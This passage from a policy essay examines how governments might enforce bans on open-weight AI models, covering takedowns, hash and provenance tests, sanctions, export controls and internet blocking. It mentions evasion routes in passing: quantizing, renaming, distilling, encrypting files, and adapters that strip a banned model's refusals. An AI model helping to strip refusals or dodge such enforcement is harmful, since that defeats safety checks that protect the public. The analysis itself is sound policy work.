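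The number of altered versions is a bigger problem for a regulator. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions accounted for 21 percent of downloads, models given further general training for 16 percent, and quantized versions for 4 percent. Many of the people who make these versions are amateurs. Developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, so banning one popular model would mean sending legal notices to many hobbyists.

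### A takedown, step by step

To take down a banned model, officials first download it from its developer and calculate a fingerprint for each file. They then send the host a notice that lists the pages, the fingerprints, the legal basis and a deadline. The host disables the pages, notifies the uploaders, and blocks anyone from uploading the same files again. Ideally it keeps a sealed copy so it can restore the pages if the notice was a mistake.

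The next step is to look for copies. The easiest place to start is the records that uploaders provide, since many name the model theirs is based on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used these records to rank about 2 million models by their number of "children", or models derived from them. The records are incomplete, however. Hugging Face has no single label for quantized models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Such searches work when uploaders want their models to be found, but someone hiding a banned model can give it any name.

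All of this has to happen quickly because, according to Hugging Face, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a notice takes a month to write, most of the people who wanted the model will already have it by the time the notice arrives.

### Matching files

The usual fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and two different files will practically never share one by accident. Hugging Face already calculates hashes for its large files, so finding exact copies of a banned file would take almost no extra work.

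But changing a single bit changes the whole hash. Here are three invented weights from a model and what happens to them in copies:

| Copy | The three weights | Same hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Original under a new name | 0.3127, −0.1184, 0.0459 | Yes |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 0.3, −0.1, 0.0 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 0.3129, −0.1183, 0.0457 | No |
| Merged with a related model | 0.3114, −0.1197, 0.0463 | No |

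Merging combines the weights of two models, in this case by averaging them. The merged model can have some of the abilities of both. All four files would probably behave similarly, but matching by hash would find only the first.

A host can do a little better by hashing small chunks of each file. Hugging Face also does this, to avoid storing the same data twice. Chunk hashing catches someone who splits a file differently or adds a few bytes at the beginning. It fails when nearly every number has changed, as in quantization. It also fails on a password-protected archive on an ordinary file storage site, since the host can't see the contents.

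Some fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a file of changes that users apply to their own copy of the original model. An adapter may be a hundredth of the model's size and contains none of the original weights. If a ban covered only those weights, someone could legally post an adapter that removes a banned model's refusals, and people who already have the model could use it.

### Tests of descent

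To find altered copies, a host needs a way to test whether one model descends from another. Some tests compare the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should not resemble each other weight by weight, whereas a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on this difference. A layer of a language model contains thousands of interchangeable units, whose order depends on the random starting numbers. If the units of two models correspond far better than they would after a random shuffle, the models almost certainly share an origin. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 open models.

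Other tests compare behavior, the only option when a company runs a model as a service and won't show the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random text openings and checked whether they chose the same next word fragment more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct.

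Those results sound good enough for a takedown system, but accuracy would fall on a real hub, where descendants of any one model are rare. Say that 5,000 of 2 million models descend from a banned one, and that a test finds 85 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

correct accusations = 5,000 × 0.85 = 4,250

false accusations = 1,995,000 × 0.01 = 19,950

Fewer than one accusation in five would be correct. For the largest models, the host can mostly avoid false accusations by checking the settings file first, because very few models on any hub have a trillion parameters arranged exactly as in Kimi. But for an 8-billion-parameter model with a common design, many thousands of unrelated models could have matching settings. A sensible host would use the behavior test only to choose which models to investigate, then compare their weights.

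There is no agreed test yet for whether one model derives from another, so accusations are hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen, because a statistical pattern across the two models' layers had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it, and its engineers replied that the same method gave fairly high scores to models nobody suspected of being related. Huawei could contest the claim publicly, but a student who received a takedown notice based on such evidence would probably just delete the model.

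People will also try to beat the tests. Anyone can reorder a model's units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison of weights but not better ones. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is a harder problem because the new model has its own weights and only its behavior resembles the original's. A legislature would have to decide whether a distilled model counts as a copy. Counting it as one would extend the ban to models trained on published chat logs, but exempting it would give a company with enough chips a legal way around the ban. It seems better to test a distilled model for dangerous abilities, as if it were new, than to try to settle whether it is a copy.

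### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a torrent of the weights, more than 200 GB, on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright complaints to websites, including one to GitHub about llama-dl, a short program that downloaded the weights but didn't contain them. GitHub removed the program.

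By then the leak could not be stopped. Within about ten days of the first torrent, a programmer had released software that ran a 4-bit version on a laptop. Meta's complaints made the model slightly harder to find, and in July the company released its successor, Llama 2, to almost everyone. The episode is weak evidence of how well a determined government would do, since Meta had no search powers and soon lost interest. It does show that a model can leak within days even when only approved researchers receive it.

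Meta's complaints also had an uncertain legal basis, because US copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights. Copyright is even less help against a model like DeepSeek R1, whose license lets anyone copy it. A government would therefore need its own power to send takedown notices. Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover federal criminal charges, so Congress could make it a crime to keep hosting a model after a valid notice.

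### Deepfake models leave Civitai

Civitai, a hub for models that make images, hosted many small adapters, each trained to reproduce one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people.

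Users had been saving copies of the banned models. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom the models depicted. A separate website let people enter a model's old Civitai address and find the new copy.

If both counts are about right, roughly one model in seven turned up again on a single site within two months. Other sites surely had more copies, though many of the remaining models may have been too obscure for anyone to save. Even so, the ban probably prevented some harm. A teenager who would have found a model of a classmate or an actress by typing a name into a popular website now had to know about the other site. People who deliberately look for such models will still find them. Making access less convenient does a lot to reduce harm from fake nudes, because casual users cause much of it,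 but does much less against a model that could help a few determined people make a pathogen.

### Sanctions and trade blocklists

The government orders of 2025 mostly targeted apps and official computers. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek's app removed from app stores for about two months, but anyone could still download the company's weights. In the United States, a defense law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. An employer can enforce such an order because it owns the machines, but forcing a public hub to delete a model takes a different kind of law.

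The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides who sent a cryptocurrency payment, are the most useful American precedent. The Treasury imposed them in August 2022 because North Korean hackers used the program to launder money. GitHub promptly deleted the program's code and closed the accounts of several developers. A month later the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored the files. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction the parts of the program that nobody owned or controlled, and the next year the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

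A sanctions order against Moonshot would probably have a similar effect. Hubs would delete Kimi within hours, whether or not the order required it, because the penalties for dealing with a sanctioned company are severe and a free model earns them little. The order would be legally weaker than it looked, because the main sanctions law doesn't let the president ban imports of "informational materials". In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason, and Congress later had to pass a separate law. Whether weights are informational materials is about as unclear as whether they are speech.

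The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping downloads. It formally restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company nothing. A hub that gives a listed company storage and technical help faces more legal risk, so the list would work mainly by making hubs wary of hosting such companies' models.

The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software is a better precedent for a ban on business use. Kaspersky could no longer sell the software in the United States or send updates to American users, but the department said people who kept using it would face no penalty. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded open model keeps working as well as it did on the first day.

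### The exemption for published material

American export controls don't apply to information that anyone can get. In January 2025, the Commerce Department tried to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded any model that its developer had published. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), this exclusion covered many open models, depending on their license terms. A company would have needed an export license to send such weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

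The rule also exempted models built on an open model, unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. According to National Law Review, the main threshold also depended on open models, because the rule didn't cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened American controls on closed models by publishing a bigger open one. The department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it on November 16, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

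Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that export law exempts the models that spread most easily because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. So in June 2026 the government used export law against two Anthropic models whose weights sat on guarded servers. Lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export at all. This history fits Khawam's advice to look for the right chokepoints, since an export rule works best on something a company still controls.

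Congress could remove the exemption for dangerous models. The ordinary rules already treat making software available for download abroad as an export, so a hub would then have to check who each user was and where they lived. Just Security objects that such identity checks would destroy the core of open access. They would also revive the constitutional dispute over encryption code, with a hub as the plaintiff.

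China has drafted a similar exemption. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them meant to prevent misuse of systems that write malicious software by themselves. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists outright prohibitions, including one on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The think tank CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. If the final rules require a Chinese company to get a license before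 publishing a new model with restricted technology, they will do more to keep such models off Hugging Face than any American notice could, though they won't remove models already there, such as Kimi K3.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that sells access to a model has to tell customers which model it is, so it's easy to check whether the company is complying with a ban. A company that rents out bare machines knows much less about what its customers run. It can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but customers normally encrypt their data, and a bank or hospital wouldn't rent from a company that read its files.

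In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. The rule never took effect. The November 2026 rule takes a narrower approach. It requires a license to export advanced chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points on the department's scale of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

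12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That might catch a Chinese developer training a model in Malaysia, but it will miss someone renting the 18 chips that Kimi K3 needs. Any threshold low enough to catch that person would also catch ordinary startups and university labs.

Identity checks help the police find a customer after a crime, as they do with bank accounts. They also create a list of everyone who rents powerful machines. Governments could reduce the risk to privacy by leaving the records with the cloud companies and requiring a court order to see them.

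### Wrongful removal

Hosts tend to remove too much, because they risk much more by leaving up a forbidden file than by deleting a lawful one. In October 2020 the American record industry got GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos, which journalists and archivists also use. GitHub restored it after 24 days. It also promised that lawyers and engineers would review similar complaints and set up a million-dollar fund to defend developers, though few hobbyists will get that much attention.

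Existing laws offer several ways to handle appeals. Under American copyright law, an uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host must restore the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. That protects uploaders fairly well, but a dangerous model that went back up could spread widely during a lawsuit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons for a removal, and large platforms must give users six months to complain and let them take the dispute to an independent body. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent and provides no counter-notice. This approach suits images because the victim can usually recognize them at a glance, which nobody can do with a dangerous model.

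For models, the procedure could depend on the evidence. A host could remove an exact copy of a banned file immediately, since mistakes are nearly impossible if officials have listed the right file. If a test instead indicates that a model was derived from a banned one, the host could suspend the page, send the uploader the result, and have an independent lab repeat the test within, for example, ten days. A judge would settle any remaining dispute. The uploader should also be able to argue that the altered model no longer has the dangerous ability. Publishing the list of removed files would let outsiders check for abuse, but it would also tell people which files to look for. Publishing only the files' hashes is a reasonable compromise, because people could confirm that a file is on the list without learning where to get it.

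Informal pressure is harder to appeal than a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court called this an unconstitutional system of censorship, even though the commission had banned nothing. If model weights count as speech, an official who privately asks Hugging Face to remove a model while hinting at sanctions could also be engaging in unconstitutional censorship.

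### Would a ban on hosting be enough?

Ethan Mollick and MacCarthy both think a government could ban hosting and business use without restricting private copies. MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, reasons that people get the weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are all subject to American law. Ordinary companies would find a model driven underground as unattractive as the rest of the dark web. MacCarthy replies to the objection that criminals will have the model anyway by saying that governments ban guns and child pornography even though criminals have those too.

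Businesses would very likely comply with a ban. A company with auditors, insurers and staff who might report it won't build a product on an illegal model to save money. The ban would also be most expensive for businesses. Many startups build on Chinese models, which made up 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads over the year to March 2026.

MacCarthy's comparisons don't support a ban on hosting alone, though, because countries that ban guns or child pornography also punish people who keep them at home. If those bans work, it is partly because possession is a crime, and a ban on hosting is meant to avoid making it one. A criminal needs only one copy of a model and perhaps a gaming computer. The ban would be a real obstacle to using a model of Kimi's size, because hardly anyone could run it without a large cloud company, but a much smaller obstacle for a model that fits on one graphics card.

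Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can make matters worse because people who can't get a model through supervised channels will use unapproved tools, foreign clouds and smuggled chips, where the authorities see less of what they do. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. In a Gartner survey, 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. Lawfare reports that after Washington's order against Anthropic in June 2026, a leading Japanese lab advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

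This evidence shows that some people get around restrictions, but not how many others give up. Smuggled chips show that the rule is being evaded, but to measure its effect we would also need to know how many chips the same buyers would have obtained without it. Employees who paste a report into a forbidden chatbot aren't much like people who search for a banned model on BitTorrent. There is also already little of the supervision that Gomes fears losing when people download models. Hugging Face can see that an account downloaded a file, but not what the person did with it afterwards. A cloud company that runs the model for customers can watch for attacks and close accounts, so the authorities would lose more information by banning that service than by banning downloads.

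Gomes's argument suggests a compromise. When a restriction comes with a supervised alternative, such as cheap access on monitored machines, more people stay where somebody can check on them. A government could make hubs delete a model that is good at hacking but let a few approved cloud companies run it for network defenders and researchers. For a model that can design pathogens, reducing the number of users seems worth losing some information, and only a few vetted labs should have such a model anyway.

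Much of the harm would fall on people outside the United States. Only 30 countries have public cloud centers with AI chips, according to figures Gomes cites, and for many of the others a free download is the only way to run a good model under their own laws. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. If the US government could empty the world's main model hub by sending one letter, other governments would have good reason to build their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers instead.

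MacCarthy admits that offshore hosts are the real enforcement problem and hopes that China will help, as it already does against child pornography and online fraud. Without that help, ModelScope could keep offering a model that Hugging Face had deleted, and the remaining option would be to block access to it.

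## Filtering the internet for models and research

A government can block a foreign hub by ordering internet providers to stop their customers from reaching it. Many countries already make providers block sites with pirated films or child pornography. Such a filter affects everyone with an internet connection, and the harm it does them depends on how precisely a provider can pick out the forbidden file. Encryption has made that much harder than it was 20 years ago.

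### What an internet provider can see

Downloading a model takes four steps. First, the computer looks up the website's name, such as modelscope.cn, in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back a numerical address. Second, it contacts the machine at that address. Third, the two machines set up an encrypted connection, during which the computer normally sends the website's name again in readable form, because one machine may serve thousands of sites. Finally, the computer requests a particular file. Encryption hides that request and the file, so the internet provider can tell that a customer is visiting ModelScope but not which model they are downloading.

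Blocklists typically contain keywords, domain names, protocols or addresses, according to the Internet Research Task Force, which studies the internet's long-term technical problems. Blocking a domain name costs very little. Most customers use their internet provider's DNS directory, and the provider can make it give a false answer for a forbidden site. But the block doesn't affect customers who use another company's directory, and some browsers use one automatically.

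Blocking a site's IP address works whichever DNS server a customer uses, because the internet provider's routers drop all traffic to that address. It also blocks every other site there, and the banned site can move to a new address.

A provider with better equipment can read the site's name as the encrypted connection begins and cut the connection without blocking neighboring sites. A newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello also hides the name. If a site uses it, the provider may see only the name of the large company that delivers the site's pages.

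Even when all the domain names are hidden, the size and timing of the traffic reveal some information. *Encrypted DNS --> Privacy?* (2019) examined a censor who can work out only the length of the domain name in an encrypted lookup and blocks every name of that length. This is crude, but the study found that some countries could tolerate the collateral blocking, depending on which popular sites had names as long as the target's.

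A provider can see the file itself only by breaking the encryption. It puts its own machine in the middle of the connection, which decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Browsers refuse such a connection unless the user's device trusts the provider's certificate, a digital ID for websites. Employers can install one on computers they own. When Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate in 2019, Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it. A government that got around this could read its citizens' bank statements and medical records as well as their model downloads. It would still miss quantized or fine-tuned copies if it matched files by hash.

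| Method | Model hub | Weights on a general file-sharing service | Research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the site's name | Every model on the hub disappears | Everybody's files disappear | Every paper on the site disappears |
| Block the address | Unrelated sites at the address may disappear too | Many businesses may lose files they need | The paper is probably on other sites anyway |
| Watch traffic patterns | Large downloads stand out, lawful or not | Large models look like backups | A paper looks like any other web page |
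| Read the contents | Finds exact copies | Finds exact copies, unless the uploader encrypted them | Finds the text, including in articles that criticize it |

Governments have found it hard to block a single page of a popular encrypted site. In August 2015 the Russian authorities ordered a block on a Wikipedia article about a kind of hashish. Providers couldn't block the article without blocking all of Wikipedia, and the regulator withdrew its order within about a day. China blocked GitHub in January 2013 and restored it within days, after programmers protested that they needed it for work. A government that wanted to suppress one paper on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, would likewise have to block the whole site or leave the paper up.

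### How long a download takes

A 4-bit copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB. At 100 million bits per second, a common speed for a home connection, the download takes:

500 × 10^9 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

| File | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Similar amount of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | 200 hours of the sharpest streaming video |
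| Trillion-parameter model, 4-bit | 500 GB | 11 hours | 70 hours of such video |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 4-bit | 4 GB | 5 minutes | Half an hour of such video |
| Research paper | 2 MB | Less than a second | One photograph |

A provider will certainly notice a customer downloading 500 GB in one night, but people also restore backups, install several large games at once or move video archives. Suppose a provider with 10 million customers flags anyone who downloads more than 400 GB in a day. If, in a given month, one customer in a thousand does so for ordinary reasons and 50 customers download a forbidden model, the provider would flag about 10,050 people, of whom 50 had downloaded the model.

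Knowing where the data came from makes a large model much easier to identify. Someone who downloaded 500 GB from ModelScope almost certainly downloaded a large model, although most of the large models there would be lawful. For the 4 GB model, even the source and size together are weak evidence, since a dataset or a few small models could be the same size. The provider can learn nothing from the size of a paper.

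BitTorrent is easier to recognize, because the user's computer exchanges pieces of a file with many others at once. A provider could block all BitTorrent traffic, but that would also block the free operating systems and other lawful files that people distribute that way. In 2007 the American provider Comcast was secretly interrupting BitTorrent connections, which the Associated Press showed by trying to share the King James Bible. The police can be more precise by joining a BitTorrent download, because anyone who joins can see the addresses of the others taking part. Film companies use this method to find people to sue.

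### What blocking did to piracy in Britain

The best evidence on whether site blocking changes behavior comes from film piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain, which covered only The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The data for the last round came from 24,620 people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. Everyone was subject to the same blocks, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

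Visits to the 53 sites fell by 88 percent. People who had used them visited paid services such as Netflix 7 to 12 percent more than they otherwise would have. Blocking 19 sites had a similar effect. Blocking only The Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site at the time, produced no lasting increase in paid viewing, because its users went to other pirate sites or used a VPN.

Danaher and colleagues think the larger rounds worked because they made piracy inconvenient. When one site disappears, most users already know another, but when dozens disappear at once, they have to search for a new one, learn to use it and worry about viruses, and some decide a subscription is less trouble.

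These results are fairly strong, but they have some limits. The study followed users for only three months after each round of blocking, so they may have found new sites later. The film industry's trade association helps fund the university program behind the research but has no control over the results. Smith's earlier summary of the 2014 data, *Website Blocking Revisited*, put the fall in total piracy among affected users at 22 percent. The 2020 paper doesn't claim a figure for the effect on other pirate sites, because the heaviest users were visiting those sites less even before the blocks. A 2024 study by several of the same researchers again found that blocking increased legal viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

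The most useful figures for judging a ban on models are for the 122 people who had made more than 50 visits a month to the sites that were about to become unavailable. Their visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to 78, which is still more than two a day. People who pirate films keep looking for new ones, and each search is another chance to give up and subscribe, whereas someone who wants a model has to get it only once and can then keep it. An 88 percent fall in visits to model hubs would therefore mean a much smaller fall in the number of determined people who end up with a copy.

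British pirates also had lawful alternatives such as Netflix. People who lost access to a forbidden model would be more likely to stop looking for it if they could use a nearly equivalent lawful one, but those who want a model precisely because it doesn't refuse requests would have no such substitute.

### Innocent websites

Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 that made internet providers block child pornography, even on sites they had no connection to. The attorney general's office sent them about 470 notices covering 376 web addresses. Most providers responded by blocking numerical addresses or whole domain names, because they had no equipment for blocking single pages. The federal court in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004) found that this cut off more than 1,190,000 innocent sites, about 3,000 for every target. The court did not count about 500,000 other sites, hosted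 by a Spanish company, that one provider had blocked because of a single page.

Laura Blain, who ran the websites of a rural community center and a charter school, lost access to both when her provider blocked an address they shared with at least 15,574 other sites. Nobody had told her about the block, and finding the cause took days of tests. Meanwhile, the attorney general's office had asked hosting services directly to delete pages in more than 70 cases, and they had complied every time. Because takedowns by hosts are far more precise than network filters, filters make sense only when a host refuses to remove a page.

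Spain shows that the problem is no smaller today. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked IP addresses linked to pirated broadcasts during matches in LALIGA, the top football league. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures censorship, compared connection tests run by volunteers in Spain from January to June 2026 with tests from Frankfurt. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90 percent of attempts failed in Spain and fewer than 1 percent failed in Germany. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that the blocks affected 554,507 of the 9.2 million domain names checked, including those of Amnesty International, UNICEF and the Australian Senate. Blocking between 4 and 20 addresses was often enough to affect more than 400,000 domain names at once.

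The damage depends heavily on which company delivers the target's pages. OONI found that each blocked address at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects millions of websites, affected about 226 domain names on average. The average at Amazon was fewer than three, but the blocks reached parts of its main file storage service, which many other businesses rely on. A single blocked address at the website builder Squarespace affected 18,592 domain names.

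Some of the counted sites may have stayed reachable through other addresses, but OONI thinks its total is too low because its volunteers tested only a sample of addresses. LALIGA blames Cloudflare for the disruption, and its *Official statement* (2025) accuses the company of knowingly protecting criminal organizations for profit. The blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad* discloses that Cloudflare paid for part of OONI's study, though OONI states that it worked independently. The raw measurements are public, so readers can check them.

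Italy's system, Piracy Shield, gives providers 30 minutes to block whatever copyright owners report. It once disrupted Google Drive, according to APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025). People also share model files on Google Drive, so a hasty block on a forbidden model could do the same. Prado's *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* describes how researchers measured the other damage. The regulator refused to publish its blocklist, so they used a leaked copy after checking entries against the official lookup tools. In June 2025 the list contained 10,918 IP addresses and 18,849 domain names. The blocks had completely cut off another 6,712 domains, and the researchers confirmed that more than 500 of these were working websites unrelated to streaming.

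This gets worse over time because hosting companies give old addresses to new customers, but the Italian blocks rarely expire. A mechanic can rent an address that a pirate used the year before. The affected sites typically stayed unreachable for months, while the pirates moved to new addresses. Nearly 77 percent of the blocked addresses were inside the European Union, where copyright owners could have taken the operators to court.

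Address blocking doesn't always cause this much harm. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the addresses on several security blocklists hosted only one domain, and fewer than a tenth hosted more than 100. A small foreign site devoted to banned models might well have an address to itself. A government could check whether an address hosts other sites before blocking it, set an expiry date for each block and publish the list of blocked addresses. But Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith reviewed the EU's laws in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (2026) and concluded that blocking carries a substantial risk of unintended harm.

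### Countries that have blocked AI sites

China has already blocked the model hub Hugging Face. Users there began complaining in 2023 that they couldn't reach it, and the company confirmed the problem that autumn. Chinese developers moved much of their everyday downloading to ModelScope and to mirrors, sites inside China that copy Hugging Face's files. But companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek kept publishing their models on Hugging Face for the rest of the world.

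The block moved ordinary users to domestic sites, which have to obey Chinese law. It evidently didn't stop Chinese developers from getting open models, since they now make the best ones, but stopping them was probably never the aim. An American or European government could try the same approach by blocking ModelScope, which would leave people with hubs that respond to takedown notices. This would probably work on most users, but as the mirrors show, one person with access to the foreign site can copy a model for everyone else.

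In January 2026, Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. Journalists soon found that Grok still answered people on the social network X, which none of the three countries had blocked. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

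These blocks did little to keep people from using the model, but they worked well as a way for governments to press xAI to change its product. xAI could change it because it ran the model on its own computers. Pressure on the developer of an open model wouldn't have changed the copies people already had.

### Companies that do the blocking themselves

Italy had ChatGPT blocked in 2023 without filtering the internet. On March 31 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company refused connections from Italy until late April. OpenAI only had to look up each visitor's IP address in a database that lists addresses by country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of Italian programmers on GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about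 half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around censorship increased.

Scott Alexander thinks the United States could use threats like this to keep Americans away from foreign AI without a Great Firewall. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that foreign companies always comply. The threat works because so many companies need American customers, banks or suppliers. The government doesn't have to maintain a blocklist or inspect anybody's traffic, and no community center loses its website because it shares an IP address with a blocked site.

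This is not always true, however. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance announced in 2019 that it would block Americans, then quietly helped its most valuable American customers stay. It pleaded guilty in 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Britain has had mixed results with its online safety and privacy rules. The image site Imgur cut off British visitors in 2025 when a regulator threatened to fine it, but the message board 4chan refused to pay a fine and sued the regulator that imposed it in an American court.

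How a site responds to US government pressure depends on what its owner could lose. Alibaba, which owns ModelScope, has shares listed in New York and a worldwide cloud business, so it would very likely block American users if the government insisted. An anonymous volunteer who runs a list of BitTorrent links has no such business to lose. Threats would therefore work on the big, convenient sites that most people use, and a filter would only need to block the small sites that refuse, where blocking does the least collateral damage.

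This approach harms civil liberties. Somebody can challenge a court order that makes a provider block a site, but users have nobody to sue when a foreign company decides that serving their country isn't worth the risk. A hub that fears American penalties may also find it simpler to block all Americans than to hide one model from them.

### What courts require of a blocking law

A judge struck down the Pennsylvania law even though the material it targeted has no constitutional protection. The judge held that the government must prove that a restriction reduces the harm and suppresses no more lawful speech than necessary. Pennsylvania proved neither. Customers of other providers could still reach the pages, anyone could use an intermediary to hide their destination, and the state had no evidence that fewer children had suffered abuse. Since the law failed even intermediate scrutiny, the judge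 didn't decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

The dispute over whether model weights are speech matters less if the US government blocks an entire hub, because hubs also contain instructions, discussions, datasets and research, much of which the First Amendment clearly protects. If the government blocked all of Hugging Face or ModelScope to reach one model, it would have to justify blocking this other material even if courts agreed that weights are not speech. It would have a better case against a site that offers little except banned models.

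The judge also objected to the procedure. Providers acted on notices that no court had reviewed, and website owners never got a hearing. The blocks stayed in place even when the content changed. To show this, one plaintiff bought an abandoned domain that AOL had blocked and put up a page about the lawsuit. An AI blocking law would need a prompt hearing before a judge and regular checks that the forbidden model is still at the blocked address.

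In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a conviction under a law aimed at users, which made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. Police had charged Lester Packingham after he thanked God on Facebook for the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Court assumed that the law was neutral about content, but held that the state couldn't close off so much lawful speech to prevent some users from contacting children, when it could punish that contact directly. A government that wanted to ban visits to a model hub would similarly have to explain why a ban on downloading particular models wasn't enough, though it could argue that a hub matters less to public debate than Facebook does.

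European law allows more blocking. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice let a court order an Austrian internet provider to block a pirate film site. The block only had to make access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying, without needlessly cutting them off from lawful material. The British piracy blocks would count as a success by that standard, but the American judge had thought that merely making access harder couldn't justify losing so much speech.

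The European Court of Human Rights has set limits on blocking websites in cases much like Laura Blain's. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website for insulting the memory of Atatürk, Turkey's founder. The telecommunications authority reported that it could do so only by blocking all of Google Sites, where millions of people kept pages. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student who published academic work there, lost access to his own site. The European court found a violation of his freedom of expression. It required that a clear law keep blocks narrow and that judges review them effectively, considering what else a block will take down and whether a milder measure would do.

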